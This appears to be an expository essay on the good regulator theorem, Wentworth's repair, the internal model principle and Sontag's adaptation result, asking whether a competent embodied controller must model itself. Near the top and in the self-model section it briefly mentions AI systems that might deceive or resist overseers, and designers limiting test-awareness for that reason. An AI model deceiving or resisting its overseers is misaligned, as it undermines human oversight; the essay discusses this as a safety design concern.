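# Must a competent controller model itself? The good regulator theorem, the internal model principle and forward models

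## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Control theory is the study of how one system can keep another in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room warm or an autopilot keeps an aircraft level. A recurring idea is that good control requires an internal model, something inside the controller that corresponds to what it controls. People usually cite two mathematical results for this idea. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presented the good regulator theorem, which came from cybernetics, the study of feedback and purposeful behaviour in machines and animals. Control theorists developed the internal model principle later in the 1970s. Neuroscientists have a related idea, the forward model, which is a process that predicts the result of a motor command before sensory feedback arrives.

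Some people draw a conclusion about the self from these results. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.
2. When an agent has a body and acts in a world that includes it, the system it controls includes the agent itself.
3. So an embodied agent that controls well must contain a model of itself.
4. So nobody can build an embodied system that is competent and has no self-model.

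Some AI designers want domain-restricted systems, which are competent in one field and largely ignorant outside it. Their reason is that a system that does not know it is an AI, or that someone is testing it, would have less information to use if it ever tried to deceive or resist the people in charge of it. If the argument holds, a system with a body cannot be both competent and ignorant in this way.

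### Where the steps come from

Step 1 comes from Conant and Ashby. They wrote that their theorem changes the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", and they applied it to the brain, which they thought must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently. Their example of regulation is a hunter firing at a passing pheasant. The disturbances are the bird's angle of flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's own posture. The regulator consists of variables in his brain, which must compensate for his posture as they do for the wind. The regulated system includes everything that affects the motion of the bird and the gun, except what is in his brain.

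Step 2 widens that system. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), the neuroscientist Anil Seth restated the theorem for living things and counted the body, the environment and their interactions as the system that a brain has to model. He did so because an organism survives by keeping internal quantities such as blood sugar and blood pressure within limits, partly through processes inside the body and partly by acting in the world. When blood sugar falls, an animal can burn stored fat or go and find food, using the same body that needs it.

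In a 2016 post on his blog Azimuth, "The Internal Model Principle", the mathematician John Baez discussed Daniel Scholten's reading of the theorem. On this reading, a regulator that has to regulate itself needs a model of itself, and self-modelling leads to self-awareness. Scholten wrote a primer on the 1970 paper for his website, the Good Regulator Project, which is now offline; *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* ranks the primer as the best explainer its author could find. Baez was among those who noticed that the 1970 proof does not establish what the paper's title claims, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

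Many people accept step 1 without going on to step 3. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* collects examples of researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics citing the two results as proof, or near-proof, that a good controller needs an internal model. One example is an advice paper for new graduate students in robot learning. Others draw conclusions that go beyond self-modelling. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), people who think machines can be conscious sometimes invoke the good regulator theorem, arguing that a sophisticated regulator must contain a model and that containing one is enough for some form of cognition or experience.

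### The control loop

A robot arm on a table holds a full cup of tea while gusts blow in through an open window. The arm must keep the cup within five degrees of upright.

The controller (or regulator) is the part of a system that chooses actions to keep some outcome within bounds. In the arm, it is a program that reads the sensors many times a second and sets the current in each motor. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed and from its goal, if it has one. The plant is whatever the controller acts on directly, which here means the motors, the metal links, the gripper and the cup. The exosystem is the outside source of the disturbances that the controller must cancel, such as the gusts. The control theorist Wonham (2018) uses the term to cover the source of signals that the controller must follow as well. If the arm had to hold the cup over a moving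 tray, the tray's motion would belong to the exosystem.

Suppose a gust of wind (the disturbance) tips the cup two degrees to the left. A tilt sensor in the gripper measures the tilt, and the program compares it with the target of zero. The difference, called the error, determines how much current goes to the wrist motor. The wrist turns and the next reading is smaller. The path from the outcome back to the controller is called feedback. A controller that works from the error alone can act only after the cup has tipped.

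With a wind gauge at the window, the program could instead brace the wrist before the gust arrived. Conant and Ashby used a cow to distinguish this kind of regulation, by cause, from regulation by error. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. Ordinarily, though, the nervous system senses the cold at the skin and reacts before the blood temperature drops. They thought regulation by error inferior because some error always remains, and they wrote their theorem mainly with regulation by cause in mind. In the corresponding question for the internal model principle, Wonham asked whether perfect tracking requires error feedback and whether it requires an internal model.

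The controller is the robot's program, and the plant includes the arm that the program moves. If "the agent" means the whole machine, then part of the agent is in the plant. If it means the program alone, the arm is part of the agent's surroundings. The mathematics does not determine which meaning to choose. Virgo and colleagues describe an agent and an environment that exchange actions and sensor readings, and they note that the state of the environment may include the agent's position within it. They regard where the agent ends as an observer's choice. Step 2 of the argument depends on that choice, and so does the meaning of "itself" in step 3.

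### Four things "self-model" can mean

The simplest candidate is a body model, a model of the agent's own limbs, motors and sensors and how they respond to commands. For the arm, this could be a table listing the length of each link, the torque each motor gives per unit of current and the lag of the tilt sensor. People have something comparable. Seth stresses that a brain has no more direct access to its own body than to the outside world and has to infer both from its signals. His evidence includes the rubber hand illusion, in which a volunteer watches experimenters stroke an artificial hand while they stroke the volunteer's real hand in time with it. The volunteer comes to feel that the artificial hand is part of their body.

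Telling self-caused signals from others is a narrower skill. When a force sensor in the wrist registers a jolt, the cause could be a gust or the arm's own braking at the end of a movement. If the program treats the braking as wind, it will correct for a disturbance that never happened and spill the tea. Biologists use the term reafference for sensory input that results from the agent's own action. To identify it, the program might need only a record of the command it has just sent and a rough expectation of how that command affects the sensor. Seth discusses the related problem of how a brain separates signals about the body from signals about the world, and suggests that the steady input from inside the body helps. The two problems overlap but are not the same, because a gust that bends the arm produces a signal about the body that the arm did not cause.

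A controller model describes the decision process itself, including the agent's attention, errors or future choices. The arm would have one if a second program tracked how often the first one overshot and slowed it down on days when it performed badly. The second program could do this without any data on link lengths.

Factual self-knowledge is knowing that one is an AI system, trained in a certain way and now being tested or used. The arm would have some if it took its instructions from a language model that could correctly answer "I am a trial unit, and this is an acceptance test". Of the four kinds of self-knowledge, this is the one that designers of domain-restricted AI most want to leave out, and the only one that seems to involve anything like a sentence about oneself.

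*The Philosopher and the Beetle* (Wotton, 2024) retells a story by the philosopher John Perry that shows what is special about modelling oneself. Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is the shopper. He already had a belief about the right man, but only the belief that he himself was that man could make him blush and stop to clean up. In the same way, the arm's computer might store a file stating that unit 12 is under test until Friday, but the file would not affect how unit 12 behaves unless something connected it with the commands the machine is sending.

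Perry's account, as Wotton presents it, also shows how simple a representation of oneself can be. Some ways of gaining information normally tell an agent only about itself, and some actions normally affect only the agent that performs them. When an animal sees food within reach, it gains information about where its own body is, and when it eats, it feeds only itself. Perry calls the store of information that links such information to such actions a self-notion. An agent can have a self-notion without being able to think "I am such-and-such", which may require language. The information in a self-notion can also be implicit. Daniel Dennett made a similar point with the hermit crab, whose design implies a shell although the crab does not, in any stronger sense, represent itself as having one.

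Wotton makes a related argument that self-representation is common, without relying on the good regulator theorem. He starts from predictive processing, a theory on which brains constantly predict their sensory input and work to reduce the error. On the standard version of the theory, attention is giving more weight to the errors that are reliable. Wotton argues that such an agent has a model of itself that can be wrong, so it must weigh errors about itself as well as errors about the world, and that in doing so it represents itself explicitly as an agent. If he is right, beetles also represent themselves this way. He finds this surprising enough that he leaves open whether to accept it or give up part of the theory.

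A system can have one of these kinds of self-model without the others. A factory arm may have an exact body model but no controller model or factual self-knowledge. A chatbot that correctly names the company that trained it has some factual self-knowledge but no body to model.

### Three ways of having a model

Conant and Ashby wrote that a good regulator must *be* a model, but the four-step argument requires an agent that *has* one. Virgo and colleagues distinguish the two. A system is a model, in roughly the 1970 sense, if it behaves like a coarser version of the thing modelled, and it has a model if its states stand for beliefs about that thing. Having a model can be a weaker or a stronger property.

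The weakest version is an attributable model, one that an observer can consistently read into a system, whether or not the system uses it. In the scheme of Virgo and colleagues, the observer assigns to each internal state of the system a set of conditions that the environment might be in. The assignment is consistent if, as the system acts and receives sensor readings, these sets change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would, with some allowance for forgetting. Even a doorstop has such a model, because it has only one state and the observer can assign it a single belief about the door that never needs to change. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously, but it meets the definition. Many different assignments can fit the same system, and the observer chooses among them.

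A recoverable model is one whose content somebody can compute from the agent's behaviour or memory. Suppose an engineer logs every command the arm issues over a year of different cups and winds, and works out from the log alone how far the wrist turns for a given current, according to the policy. The figure might be wrong for the real wrist, but the log constrains it, and another engineer with the same log and method would get the same result. Virgo and colleagues mention machine-learning research of this type, which extracts world models from agents trained on several tasks. The engineer's success does not show whether the program ever looks up a figure for the wrist.

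A used model is an internal variable or process that the agent consults to make a prediction, which it then acts on. Before it lifts the cup, the arm's program might run the planned motor currents through its table of link lengths and torques, calculate that the cup would tip by seven degrees, and select a slower lift. Altering the table would change the lift. Thobani argues that something counts as a model only if it makes predictions that represent the target and the agent can use them to guide its actions. Many researchers also want a model to run offline, so that an organism can consider an action's effects without carrying it out. Thobani thinks that less independence from incoming signals might be enough.

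We can classify any result in this debate by asking what the model represents and whether it is attributable, recoverable or used. There are four kinds of self-model and three ways of having one, so step 3 of the argument has twelve possible readings. The weakest reading requires only that an observer could describe the arm's program as if it had beliefs about the arm. The strongest requires the machine to know that it is an AI under test and to take this into account when it decides what to do.

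## The good regulator theorem

The 1970 paper is still well regarded. The anthology *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* devotes a chapter to it, and Crutchfield's introductory essay there, *Requisite Complexity*, describes today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics. In November 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism* granted "entirely" that regulation needs an internal model, and denied only that this has any bearing on consciousness. Conant and Ashby proved something much narrower than the claim that regulation needs an internal model.

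### The set-up

Conant and Ashby took their description of regulation from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and illustrated it with an airport. The disturbances, D, include snow and mechanical emergencies. The system, S, is what the regulator has to deal with, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The regulator, R, is what happens in the control tower. The outcome, Z, is what then happens at the airport, good or bad. The disturbances affect S, and the regulator gets information about them by some route. S and R together determine the outcome through a fixed function, Z = ψ(R, S).

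The obvious definition of success is that the outcome always falls within some set of good outcomes. Conant and Ashby described this definition, and another based on the average size of the error, but used neither in the theorem. They defined successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂ (1/p(z))

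The sum runs over all possible outcomes z, and the unit is the bit. H(Z) is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which outcome occurred. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. Conant and Ashby liked this measure because it works even for outcomes that people can only sort into categories, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

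A dial that turns full circle through four positions, numbered 0 to 3, shows how the measure behaves. The dial starts at a random position S, with each position equally likely. The regulator then turns it R clicks forward, so it ends at Z = (S + R) mod 4, the remainder when S + R is divided by 4.

| S | Z if R is always 0 | R = −S mod 4 | Z | Best R using only 0 and 1 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
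| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A regulator that always takes the same action leaves the dial as random as before, so H(Z) is 2 bits. One that turns the dial by −S mod 4 always brings it back to 0, so H(Z) is 0. If the regulator can only leave the dial alone or turn it one click, it can reach each final position from only two starting positions. No outcome can have a probability above one half, so the lowest possible H(Z) is 1 bit.

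### The proof

The proof does not use D. It assumes a fixed probability for each state of S and describes a regulator by p(r|s), the probability that it takes action r when the system is in state s. Together with ψ, these determine the probability of every outcome, and therefore the entropy H(Z). A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(r|s) gives a lower H(Z).

The main step in the proof is a lemma that if an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂ in the same state s, both actions must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that r₁ leads to z₁ and r₂ leads to a different outcome z₂, where z₁ is at least as likely overall as z₂. If the regulator took r₁ slightly more often in state s and r₂ slightly less, a small probability δ would move from z₂ to z₁, and the probabilities of the other outcomes would stay the same. As δ grows, the entropy of the outcomes changes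 at the rate log [(p(z₂) − δ) / (p(z₁) + δ)], which is negative because the numerator is smaller than the denominator. The changed regulator would therefore have a lower entropy than the supposedly optimal one, which is a contradiction.

Suppose the dial's regulator follows the −S rule except when S is 0, when it tosses a coin to decide whether to stay put or turn one click. The dial then ends at 0 seven times in eight and at 1 otherwise, so the entropy is about 0.54 bits, compared with 0 if the regulator always followed the −S rule.

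The lemma still allows a regulator to choose at random between actions that have the same effect. If the dial's regulator could also turn it four clicks, a full circle, it could choose at random between four clicks and none without affecting the result. The last step of the proof removes this randomness by fixing one of the equivalent actions for each state. H(Z) stays the same, and the regulator now has one action for each state of S, so its behaviour is a mapping h from S to R. Conant and Ashby called such regulators the simplest. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state.

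"Model" here means only that mapping. They wrote that the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping ...". For the dial, h is a list with four entries: do nothing at 0, turn three clicks at 1, two at 2 and one at 3. They added that when the statistics of S drift slowly, the mapping will drift with them. The −S rule works whatever the statistics are, but the regulator with only two actions would have to adapt. If the dial came to start at 0 and 3 two times in five each, the rule in the table would still give 1 bit, while a rule that moved the dial to 0 from both positions would give about 0.72.

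Conant and Ashby also assumed, to keep the proof short, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The dial violates this assumption, because a regulator that always brings it to 1 does as well as one that always brings it to 2 or 3. Harwood showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that the assumption is unnecessary.

### Gaps in the theorem

Despite its title, the 1970 paper does not prove that every good regulator is a model, a mismatch that Virgo and colleagues point out. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models and called these "unnecessarily complex". They counted only randomness as complexity, so a regulator that simulated every molecule of the dial before turning it would still be simple if it always did the same thing in the same state.

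Some regulators that the theorem covers have nothing anyone would call a model. Suppose the dial has a reset button that returns it to 0 from any position. A regulator that always presses the button achieves an entropy of 0. Its action is a function of S, but a constant one, so it needs no information about the dial. Erdogan (2021), in *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"*, gives the example of an agent that always closes its eyes because this reliably produces the same final state. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects that a regulator that receives S and passes it on unchanged also counts as a model, however complicated S is. Thobani's triviality objection to the internal model principle is related.

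Low entropy can also mean a reliably bad outcome. If the dial controls a stove and 3 is full heat, a regulator that always leaves it at 3 is as good, by this measure, as one that always turns the stove off. Erdogan suggests giving the regulator a goal state and maximising the chance of reaching it, and thinks the theorem would still hold. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a reader imagined a city where rubbish tends to pile up. A regulator that tried to clear it would sometimes fail, so the outcome would vary, while one that did nothing would count as good because the streets would reliably be full of rubbish. Another reader replied that "good" in the paper just means good at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby had stated their definition.

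Wentworth replied that the choice of measure matters less than it seems, because Z can be any variable. To turn a problem about getting valuable outcomes into one about entropy, attach some coin flips to each outcome, with more flips for worse outcomes. A regulator that avoids bad outcomes then also avoids entropy. A later commenter found that this does not quite work, because the total entropy includes the uncertainty about which outcome occurs as well as the coin flips. Correcting for this makes the value of an outcome depend on how probable the regulator has made it. Harwood defends entropy more modestly, arguing that a narrow spread of outcomes is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat could average 25°C by letting the room range evenly from −25°C to 75°C, but a better one would keep it close to 25°C.

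The most serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the theorem is that Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator's action depend directly on S, while their diagram has the regulator receiving information about the disturbances, perhaps imperfectly. Wentworth points out that these are different problems and that Conant and Ashby switch from one to the other without comment. On the dial, a regulator that could see only whether S was odd or even could not follow the −S rule, and the best it could do is 1 bit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits Conant and Ashby with the useful idea of defining a model by its matching structure, but does not apply the theorem to neural networks, partly because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

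Even when the regulator has full knowledge of S, the mapping is not what AI researchers usually mean by a model. Erdogan makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A model in that field predicts what would follow from any action in any state, whereas Conant and Ashby's mapping is only a policy, which gives the action to take in each state. For the dial, such a model is a table with sixteen entries, giving the final position for each combination of S and R. The theorem provides only a four-entry list of what to do, which is not enough to work out where the dial would end up if the regulator did something else. Researchers distinguish model-based methods, which learn the larger table or something like it, from model-free methods, which do not. Erdogan observes that model-free methods also have models by Conant and Ashby's definition.

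Practical examples of the theorem are also hard to find. A commenter on Harwood's post asked for one and argued that a room thermostat does not qualify, because it senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and never the outside causes. It also works continuously, whereas the theorem does not involve time. Harwood answered that one can imagine the process repeating at every time step, but he agreed that it is a toy model and could not offer an example that would meet all the objections. He was interested in what it takes to be an agent, and for continuous systems he recommended the internal model principle. *From Maps to Metabolism* nevertheless uses a thermostat as its illustration and describes it as containing a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". One could force the thermostat into the scheme by letting S be the temperature now and Z the temperature a minute later.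 The "model" would then be the rule that turns the heating on below 19°C.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's repair begins by replacing full knowledge of S with an observation, X, which may reveal a lot about S or very little. It also replaces entropy with expected utility. Every outcome has a numerical value u(Z), and the regulator should choose the action with the highest value on average. After an observation x, the average value of an action r is

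Σ P(s|x) · E[u(Z) | r, s]

with the sum running over the states s. E[u(Z) | r, s] is the average value of the outcome when the regulator takes action r in state s. P(s|x) is called the posterior distribution: the probabilities of the different states, given the observation. The observation enters the formula only through these probabilities. If two observations lead to the same posterior, they pose the same problem, and a regulator with no unnecessary variation in its behaviour will respond to both in the same way. Its action is therefore a function of the posterior.

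Suppose the regulator can see a lamp but not the dial, and that red and orange light both mean the dial is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The regulator scores a point if the dial ends at 0. Staying put and turning the dial three clicks each succeed half the time. A regulator that stayed put on red and turned the dial three clicks on orange would score as well as any other, but it would treat two identical situations differently for no reason.

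Wentworth was unsure whether the same result holds for entropy, where a choice made after one observation can affect the best choice after another. In the dial example, a regulator that sees S and always stays put makes the outcome certain for each value of S, yet the entropy over all of them is 2 bits. Harwood proved that the result still holds. If a regulator chooses action a with probability q after some observation, and action b otherwise, its overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always choosing a or always choosing b after that observation. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly greater if the parts differ. So one of the two pure choices gives lower entropy, unless both give the same distribution. The same reasoning applies when a regulator responds differently to observations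 with the same posterior. Harwood's proof also allows Z to depend on chance as well as on R and S, which the 1970 proof does not.

The results so far are about behaviour. A regulator may act as if it had calculated the posterior when it contains only a list of lamp colours and actions. Wentworth's final version addresses the regulator's internals by giving it a memory. The regulator sees X, stores something, M, and loses access to X. Later it receives more information, Y, and has to choose its action from M and Y alone. Which actions are good depends on Y, so in Wentworth's terms, Y determines which game the regulator will play.

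In the dial example, suppose the regulator briefly sees S at noon. At one o'clock it receives a message specifying a position Y, and it must turn the dial there without looking. The right action is Y − S mod 4. Because the regulator can't know Y at noon, it must store the value of S, which takes 2 bits. If the messages specified only whether the position should be even or odd, it would need just 1 bit, to record whether S was even or odd.

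Wentworth gives four conditions under which a regulator must store a model of this kind:

1. It makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one instalment, and the regulator has to keep something from the earlier one until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so M contains as little as optimal decisions allow.
4. The later information can set a wide enough variety of tasks. Whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best actions differ.

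Under these conditions M is equivalent to the posterior distribution over S, in the sense that two observations, x and x′, give the same M exactly when they give the same posterior. The proof assumes for simplicity that each posterior has only one optimal strategy, where a strategy specifies an action for every possible Y. If x and x′ give the same posterior, they have the same optimal strategy, so a memory that stores no more than necessary will not distinguish them. If they give different posteriors, the optimal actions differ for some Y, so the strategies differ. M must then differ too, because the regulator has only M to determine which strategy to follow. Wentworth argues that the limit on storage makes the assumption of a single optimal strategy unnecessary.

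This result is much better than the original, and its conditions show when a regulator could fall outside it. A regulator with plenty of storage could keep a photograph of the dial, or all its raw sensor readings, without ever extracting anything about S from them. One with a narrow range of tasks could keep only what those tasks required. The proof also assumes perfect decisions, so it does not cover a regulator that is merely very good. Later theorems about learned agents relax this restriction.

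M is a recoverable model in the sense used earlier, since someone who knew how the regulator encoded its memory could read the posterior from it. The regulator acts on M but may not use it to predict anything. The proof shows that strategies correspond one to one with posteriors, so the memory could just as well be a plan such as "if the message is 0, turn three clicks; if it is 1, stay put". That plan contains the same information as "the dial is at 1", and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either description.

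### How readers received the repair

One reader of Wentworth's post concluded that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. Other readers explained that the training data correspond to X, the network's weights to the memory M, and a new image for the trained network to classify to the later information Y. The first reader conceded that real training data would probably not be varied enough to fully meet the condition about tasks, and expected a network to store whatever had mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth thought this was basically right, but added that applying the theorem to a particular network would take careful work to decide which part plays which role, and that the answer would differ between architectures.

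Another commenter disputed Wentworth's statement that M has to store exactly the posterior. Very different systems can lead to the same optimal M, so an investigator could not recover the system from M without also knowing the regulator's strategies. On this view, the whole regulator encodes the posterior. For the dial, the memory might contain the symbol B after a glimpse of position 1, but B is connected with position 1 only by what the regulator does when B is in its memory. The objection does not invalidate the proof, but it matters to anyone hoping to find a model by searching one component of a machine.

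Wentworth called the repair a side project. He was more interested in when a regulator's internal structure mirrors its environment's, part for part, than in when the regulator merely holds the right information. The repaired theorem does not address when such mirroring occurs.

### The regulator is not part of the system

None of these results includes the controller among the things it models. Conant and Ashby defined S as the events in *the rest* of the system, excluding the regulator. In the hunter example, S would therefore include the arms that swing the gun, but not the brain that directs them. The theorem implies that a simple, optimal brain would respond consistently to the state of the hunter's arms, but it implies nothing about whether his brain represents itself.

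Extending the theorem by counting the regulator R as part of S makes it empty. R is then automatically a function of S, since the state of S includes the state of R, and even a regulator that acted entirely at random would satisfy the theorem. In an online exchange about Conant and Ashby, one participant applied the theorem to brains and "self-referential agents", and another objected that it provides only a mapping from the states of the system to the states of the regulator. The first then agreed that the original theorem does not require the regulator to be inside the system it regulates, and said that he was extending it.

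A more promising move is to add a second regulator to regulate the first, like the program that slows a robot arm's main controller on days when it performs badly. For the second program, the first is part of S, and if the second is optimal and simple, its actions must be a function of what the first is doing. In a weak sense, that is a model of a controller. But the second program is still outside its own S, and a third program added to regulate it would be outside its own S too.

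Wentworth's version also keeps the regulator out of S, but it lets us ask more precisely which facts about the body the memory has to hold. M only needs to distinguish observations that lead to different posteriors. If the links of a robot arm never change length, no observation changes the probabilities concerning them, and a minimal memory will contain nothing about them. The designer can build the lengths into the fixed rule that turns M and Y into an action. The charge in the arm's battery does vary. If the early observation carries information about the charge, and some later task calls for a different action when the battery is low, the memory has to keep that information.

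Virgo and colleagues directly address agents that regulate themselves. In their version of the theorem, the target can be a condition of the environment, such as a room between 19°C and 25°C, or of the agent, such as its own body temperature. The proof is the same in both cases, and the beliefs that an observer can attribute to the agent are always about its environment. They draw the informal corollary that every good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment, which they call "perhaps surprising".

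## The internal model principle of control theory

Thermostats and other feedback controllers fit Conant and Ashby's theorem badly, because they respond to the outcome and work continuously. Control theorists have a separate result for them, the internal model principle. It applies when the error must fall to zero, and must still do so if the plant changes a little.

### A steady disturbance

Suppose the robot arm holds its cup in a steady breeze. Let x be the tilt of the cup in degrees, u the command to the wrist motor and d the push of the breeze. A simple equation for the tilt is

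dx/dt = −ax + bu + d

The left side is the rate at which the tilt changes. The number a measures how strongly the cup tends to right itself, and b measures how strongly the wrist responds to a command. The controller has to bring x to zero.

The obvious rule is to push back in proportion to the tilt, u = −kx, where the number k is called the gain. The cup comes to rest when dx/dt is zero, which happens at

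x = d / (a + bk)

If a, b and d are all 1 and k is 9, the cup settles at a tilt of 0.1 degrees. A gain of 99 reduces this to 0.01, but no finite gain reduces it to zero. The motor pushes only while the cup is tilted, so if the tilt vanished, the push would stop and the breeze would tip the cup again. According to Wonham, engineers understood by the 1930s that error feedback alone needs a high gain to make the final error small.

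The remedy is to have the controller also keep a running total of the error, z, so that dz/dt = x, and to use the rule

u = −9x − 9z

The total keeps changing as long as the cup tilts, so the system can come to rest only at x = 0. The motor must then exactly oppose the breeze, which means 9bz = d. With b and d equal to 1, z stops at 1/9 and the command is −1. If the breeze doubles, z rises to 2/9. The stored value now represents the disturbance, although the arm has no wind gauge. Engineers call the running total an integrator. It is the "I" in PID control, the most common control method in industry.

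### An oscillating disturbance

If the wind instead comes in regular gusts, with d = sin t, the controller with the integrator leaves the cup rocking by about 0.08 degrees each way, hardly better than the 0.1 degrees with the proportional rule alone. To hold the cup still, the motor would have to push with −sin t while the tilt sensor stayed at zero. An integrator whose input is zero holds a constant value, so it cannot produce a sine wave.

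An oscillator can. Suppose the controller stores two numbers that change according to

dz₁/dt = z₂
dz₂/dt = −ω²z₁ + x

When x is zero, these equations produce a sine wave of frequency ω that continues indefinitely. Any remaining error changes the wave's size and timing. Setting ω = 1 to match the gusts and using the rule u = −9x − 9z₂ makes the tilt die away completely. The frequencies must match for this to happen. If the gusts came ten per cent faster than the oscillator, the cup would keep rocking by about 0.02 degrees.

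In both examples, the controller contains the equation that generates the disturbance. A constant obeys dd/dt = 0, and an integrator with no input obeys dz/dt = 0. A sine wave obeys the oscillator's equations with x set to zero. A controller of this type would need both an integrator and an oscillator to cancel a steady breeze plus gusts.

### Francis and Wonham's theorem

The examples show that copying the disturbance's equation can work. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that it is also necessary for linear systems. In a linear system, doubling every cause doubles every effect, and separate effects add up. Their theorem covers controllers that keep the system stable and the final error at zero even when certain parameters change slightly. Any such controller must use feedback of the error and must contain a "suitably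 reduplicated model" of the exosystem's dynamics inside the feedback loop. "Reduplicated" means that the controller needs a copy for each error it has to remove. If the cup can tilt forwards as well as sideways, the arm needs two integrators. In 1976 they extended the result to mildly nonlinear systems with steady disturbances.

Conversely, if the loop is stable and the controller has both feedback and the internal model, it stays accurate when the plant changes (Isidori and Marconi, 2008, *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*).

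The theorem would be false without the requirement that the controller keep working when the plant changes. Suppose an engineer knows that b and d are both 1, and adds a constant push of −1 to the proportional rule. The error then goes to zero without an integrator. But if a stronger motor raises b to 2, the constant push is too strong and the cup settles on the other side of upright.

| Rule | Final tilt if b = 1 | Final tilt if b = 2 |
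|---|---|---|
| u = −9x | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| u = −1 − 9x | 0 | −0.053 |
| u = −9x − 9z | 0 | 0 |

Even with a wind gauge to measure d, the controller would need the exact value of b to send the correct command, −d/b. Isidori and Marconi describe a general method of this kind, dynamic inversion, which calculates in advance the exact command that will produce the desired motion. It requires "perfect knowledge" of both the plant and the signal to be followed. In linear systems, then, a designer who knows the plant exactly may be able to leave out the model of the exosystem, while one who includes that model can work with a rough idea of the plant.

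### Wonham's abstract version

The 1975 proof depends on linear algebra. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, reached a similar conclusion using only sets of states and rules for moving between them, and his 2018 note gives a simplified version. The whole system consists of the exosystem, the controller and the plant. At each time step, a fixed rule takes the whole system from its present state to the next one. The exosystem also has its own rule, which the controller and plant do not affect. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience".

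The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The system is internally stable. Wherever it starts, it settles after a finite number of steps into a pattern in which each state of the exosystem goes with exactly one state of the controller and plant.
2. Regulation is perfect. Once the system has settled, the error is always zero.
3. The controller works by error feedback. While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
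4. The exosystem is detectable. Someone who watched only the controller, once the system had settled, could eventually work out what state the exosystem had been in.

Three conclusions follow. While the error is zero, the controller moves from each state to the next by a single rule of its own. This rule copies the exosystem's rule. Advancing the exosystem one step and then finding the matching controller state gives the same result as finding the matching controller state first and then advancing the controller one step. The copy is faithful because different exosystem states always correspond to different controller states, so the controller needs at least as many states as the exosystem.

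The proof of faithfulness is by contradiction. Suppose two different exosystem states went with the same controller state. By error feedback, the controller would then go through the same sequence of states forever in both cases. Nobody watching the controller could tell the two cases apart, which contradicts detectability.

*Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, a post for AI safety researchers, works through a small example. A target moves round a ring of squares, one square to the right at each step, and an agent on the same ring is supposed to stay with it. The agent moves one square to the right if it is on the target's square, and otherwise it waits. On a ring of twelve squares, the target reaches a waiting agent within eleven steps, and from then on they move together. The four assumptions hold, so the agent's rule must copy the target's. Both rules are indeed "add one,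 and go from the last square back to the first".

In this example, the controller's state is the agent's position. The agent's body serves as the model of the target, and nothing serves as a model of the body.

Wonham also showed that error feedback can be derived from the requirement that regulation stay perfect while the parameters of the exosystem, controller and plant vary. He assumes that they vary enough that, at any point in the exosystem's cycle, the plant could be in any of its states. If the controller's next state depended on the plant's present state, some of these variations would put the controller in the wrong state. The controller's next state can therefore depend only on its own present state, which is what error feedback means, and the internal model follows as before.

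The abstract theorem covers a wide range of systems, but its rules are deterministic, so it does not cover decisions under uncertainty. It also describes a system only after it has settled. According to the post on the ring example, non-trivial examples are very hard to find. Wonham wrote that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and left adaptation and learning for others to investigate. It is also disputed whether a matching of states like this one should be called a model.

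### Systems without a separate controller

Francis and Wonham assumed that the controller can be distinguished from the plant, and that the plant can vary while the controller stays the same. A living cell has no obvious boundary between the two. Sontag (2002), in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, proved a version of the principle for nonlinear systems that requires neither a boundary nor robustness to changes in the plant. He studied adaptation in the biologist's sense, in which some quantity in an organism responds to a stimulus and then returns to its usual level even though the stimulus continues.

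Another condition has to replace robustness, because a system whose output never moves adapts perfectly to every input and contains no model. Sontag required sudden changes in the input to show up in the output. He added two technical conditions, which linear systems meet automatically, and assumed that the exosystem keeps returning close to its earlier states. This last assumption allows constant signals and sine waves but rules out signals that grow steadily.

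Under these conditions, a change of variables can divide the system into two parts. The first receives the outside signal. The second receives only the output, and when the output is at its target level, this part can generate every signal to which the system adapts. Sontag intuitively describes the second part as producing a best guess of the outside signal from how far the output is off target.

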